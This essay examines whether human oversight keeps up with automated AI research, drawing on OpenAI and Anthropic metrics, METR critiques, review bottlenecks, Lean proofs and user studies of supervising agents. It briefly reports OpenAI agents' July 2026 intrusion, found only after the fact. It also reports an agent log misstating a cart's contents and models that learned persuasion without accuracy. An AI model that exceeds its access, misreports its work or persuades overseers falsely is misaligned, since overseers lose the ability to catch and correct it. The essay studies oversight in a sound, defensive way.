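Research at the large AI companies is less open-ended than the Darwin Gödel Machine but much more consequential. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI measured this with its own metrics.

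OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. As partial support, it reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a small share of the text could still contain a large share of the decisions. A research plan can fit into a paragraph while the code for it runs to thousands of lines.

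The figures on intervention are more informative. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So researchers do more than approve finished work, and the agents often depend on their help. But the figure doesn't show whether people prevented something harmful, fixed a bug or changed their minds. It also covers only tasks that an AI classifier judged successful. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may include the results that were hardest to judge.

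Intervening takes attention, and each researcher has more agents to oversee. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the humans. If the researchers had done nothing but watch the agents, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

Agents have also replaced some contact between colleagues. Several teams used to hold sessions where they helped researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. That saves time, but it may mean fewer people see each experiment.

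OpenAI discovered its agents' July 2026 intrusion only after it had happened. The company then temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. People could therefore still stop the work, even though they had not noticed the problem in time.

OpenAI imposed a second restriction on 7 August, after early evidence that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction. In an open-ended search, halting one line of descent could likewise speed up the others unless people also limit total computation.

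Anthropic's figures suggest a similar shift. *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

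Such figures are hard to convert into research progress. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa adds that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did. According to The Decoder, Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates productivity.

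METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which drew on a survey of staff about their use of AI models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

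METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. This objection applies to all these accounts. A company can truthfully say that people supervise every project even if the projects move too fast for the supervision to achieve much.

Self-reports can show how much work agents do and how often people step in, but not how many errors people missed, because nobody recorded those. They also offer no comparison with the same research under less supervision, so an outsider can't tell how much safety the supervisors add. A company could learn more by planting known faults in its agents' work and counting how many its researchers find.

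### Can reviewers keep up?

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions of unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors, who were better judges than most reviewers would be, to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but these authors rejected the research in both case studies. A run with a different AI model on one of the papers gave similar results.

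The authors had worked on the same questions, so they knew what a good answer required. This suggests review can stop poor research even when the engineering is complete. Two cases are too few to estimate how often it would. An open-ended search would also raise questions nobody had studied, so its reviewers would lack the prior experience these authors had.

Even good reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) names the problem in its title. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. This is expected under Amdahl's law, since when one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the whole.

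Suppose an engineer used to spend half the time writing code and half reviewing it. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast and review stays the same, a change takes 56% of the original time, and review accounts for 89% of what remains. The engineer can finish only 1.8 times as many changes. To merge eight times as many in the same number of hours, people would have to cut the review time for each one to a quarter, even if writing took no time at all:

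| Changes merged, compared with before | Review time left per change, if writing takes no time |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 100% |
| 4 times | 50% |
| 8 times | 25% |

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that engineers can spend all their time on review. If writing a change still takes an eighth as long as it used to, then at eight times the volume, writing takes up half of their hours, and each change gets only an eighth of its former review time.

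A company in this position can slow down, accept lighter review or hand some of the checking to AI. OpenAI seems to be doing the last of these, at least in part, since its usage data show its agents increasingly monitoring training runs as well as writing the code for them.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a computer can take over much of the reviewing. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI said results without such a proof could contain errors.

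If a referee needed a week for each manuscript, reviewing all 722 would take one person about 14 years. If every manuscript had a Lean proof and the referee needed half a day to check what it proves, the work would take about 1.4 years. These times are illustrative, but they show why formal proof appeals to people who want oversight to keep pace with AI.

A Lean proof establishes that a conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Someone still has to confirm that these express the theorem people care about. For example, if the definition of "special" accidentally fitted no number, Lean would accept a proof that every "special" number is even, and a person would have to notice that the theorem is empty. People also have to decide which correct theorems are worth knowing, a worry Hughes and colleagues had about a search across all of mathematics.

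Formal proof replaces human judgement where people can state exactly what they want. The original Gödel machine was supposed to meet that condition, but Zhang and colleagues abandoned that approach because they couldn't prove that changes to a coding agent would help. Harmlessness would be at least as hard to prove, but developers could still prove narrower properties, such as that a program never writes outside a certain folder, which would leave reviewers with less to check.

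### How well people supervise agents

Most agents produce work that no computer can fully verify, so a person has to read it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in three studies with 12 participants each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. It shows users its plan and each action, asks for approval before irreversible steps and lets them take control at any time. It isn't open-ended, but its users have most of the powers that proposals for human steering would give overseers.

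In the first study, employees of a large technology company, all familiar with AI agents, supervised three tasks at once. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

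Participants working with the agent got 16 of 31 attempts wrong, although any of them could have done these tasks alone. The limit on what people can evaluate therefore depends on attention as well as ability. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A reasonable approach can still lead to a wrong answer, for instance when the agent overlooks part of a web page.

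For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster with the interface, but their accuracy improved by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants using the interface missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than when they missed one without it. The study had 12 participants, so all three estimates are imprecise, and a larger study might find a real gain in accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to judge oversight tools by how fast or confident they make reviewers.

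Participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct result while the agent was working. This is a reason to keep people involved in steering, because a preference model fitted at the start could not have captured criteria that people had not yet formed. These changes also make people's approval a less stable target for training.

These studies tested people who were new to the system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people become worse overseers the longer they use such systems. They draw on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Operators get less practice as a machine does more of the work, so they are least prepared when it fails. Overseers of AI agents also tire of approving request after request and stop paying close attention.

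Experience doesn't fully protect overseers from trusting AI systems too readily. Mitchell and colleagues review a study in which experienced developers supervising coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine accepts new agents on much the same basis, so a human reviewer with these habits would add little to the automatic check.

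Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop with preference-based training. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired or inattentive overseers, the agents learn from those lapses and would then be harder to supervise well. Similarly, the models in the experiment by Wen and colleagues became better at persuading people without becoming more accurate.

Much of the evidence in their position paper comes from other kinds of automation or from early studies of chatbots. The paper doesn't measure how quickly overseers of AI research lose their skills. It contradicts Weston and Foerster's hope that working with AI will make people more capable, but neither side has yet followed a group of researchers long enough to settle the matter.

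Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers build in pauses at important decisions, and that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that maintains their expertise. These measures take time that the agents were supposed to save. They may also become more necessary as the agents improve. If OpenAI's agents need fewer interventions, its researchers will get less practice at intervening, and the problems left for them will probably be the hardest.
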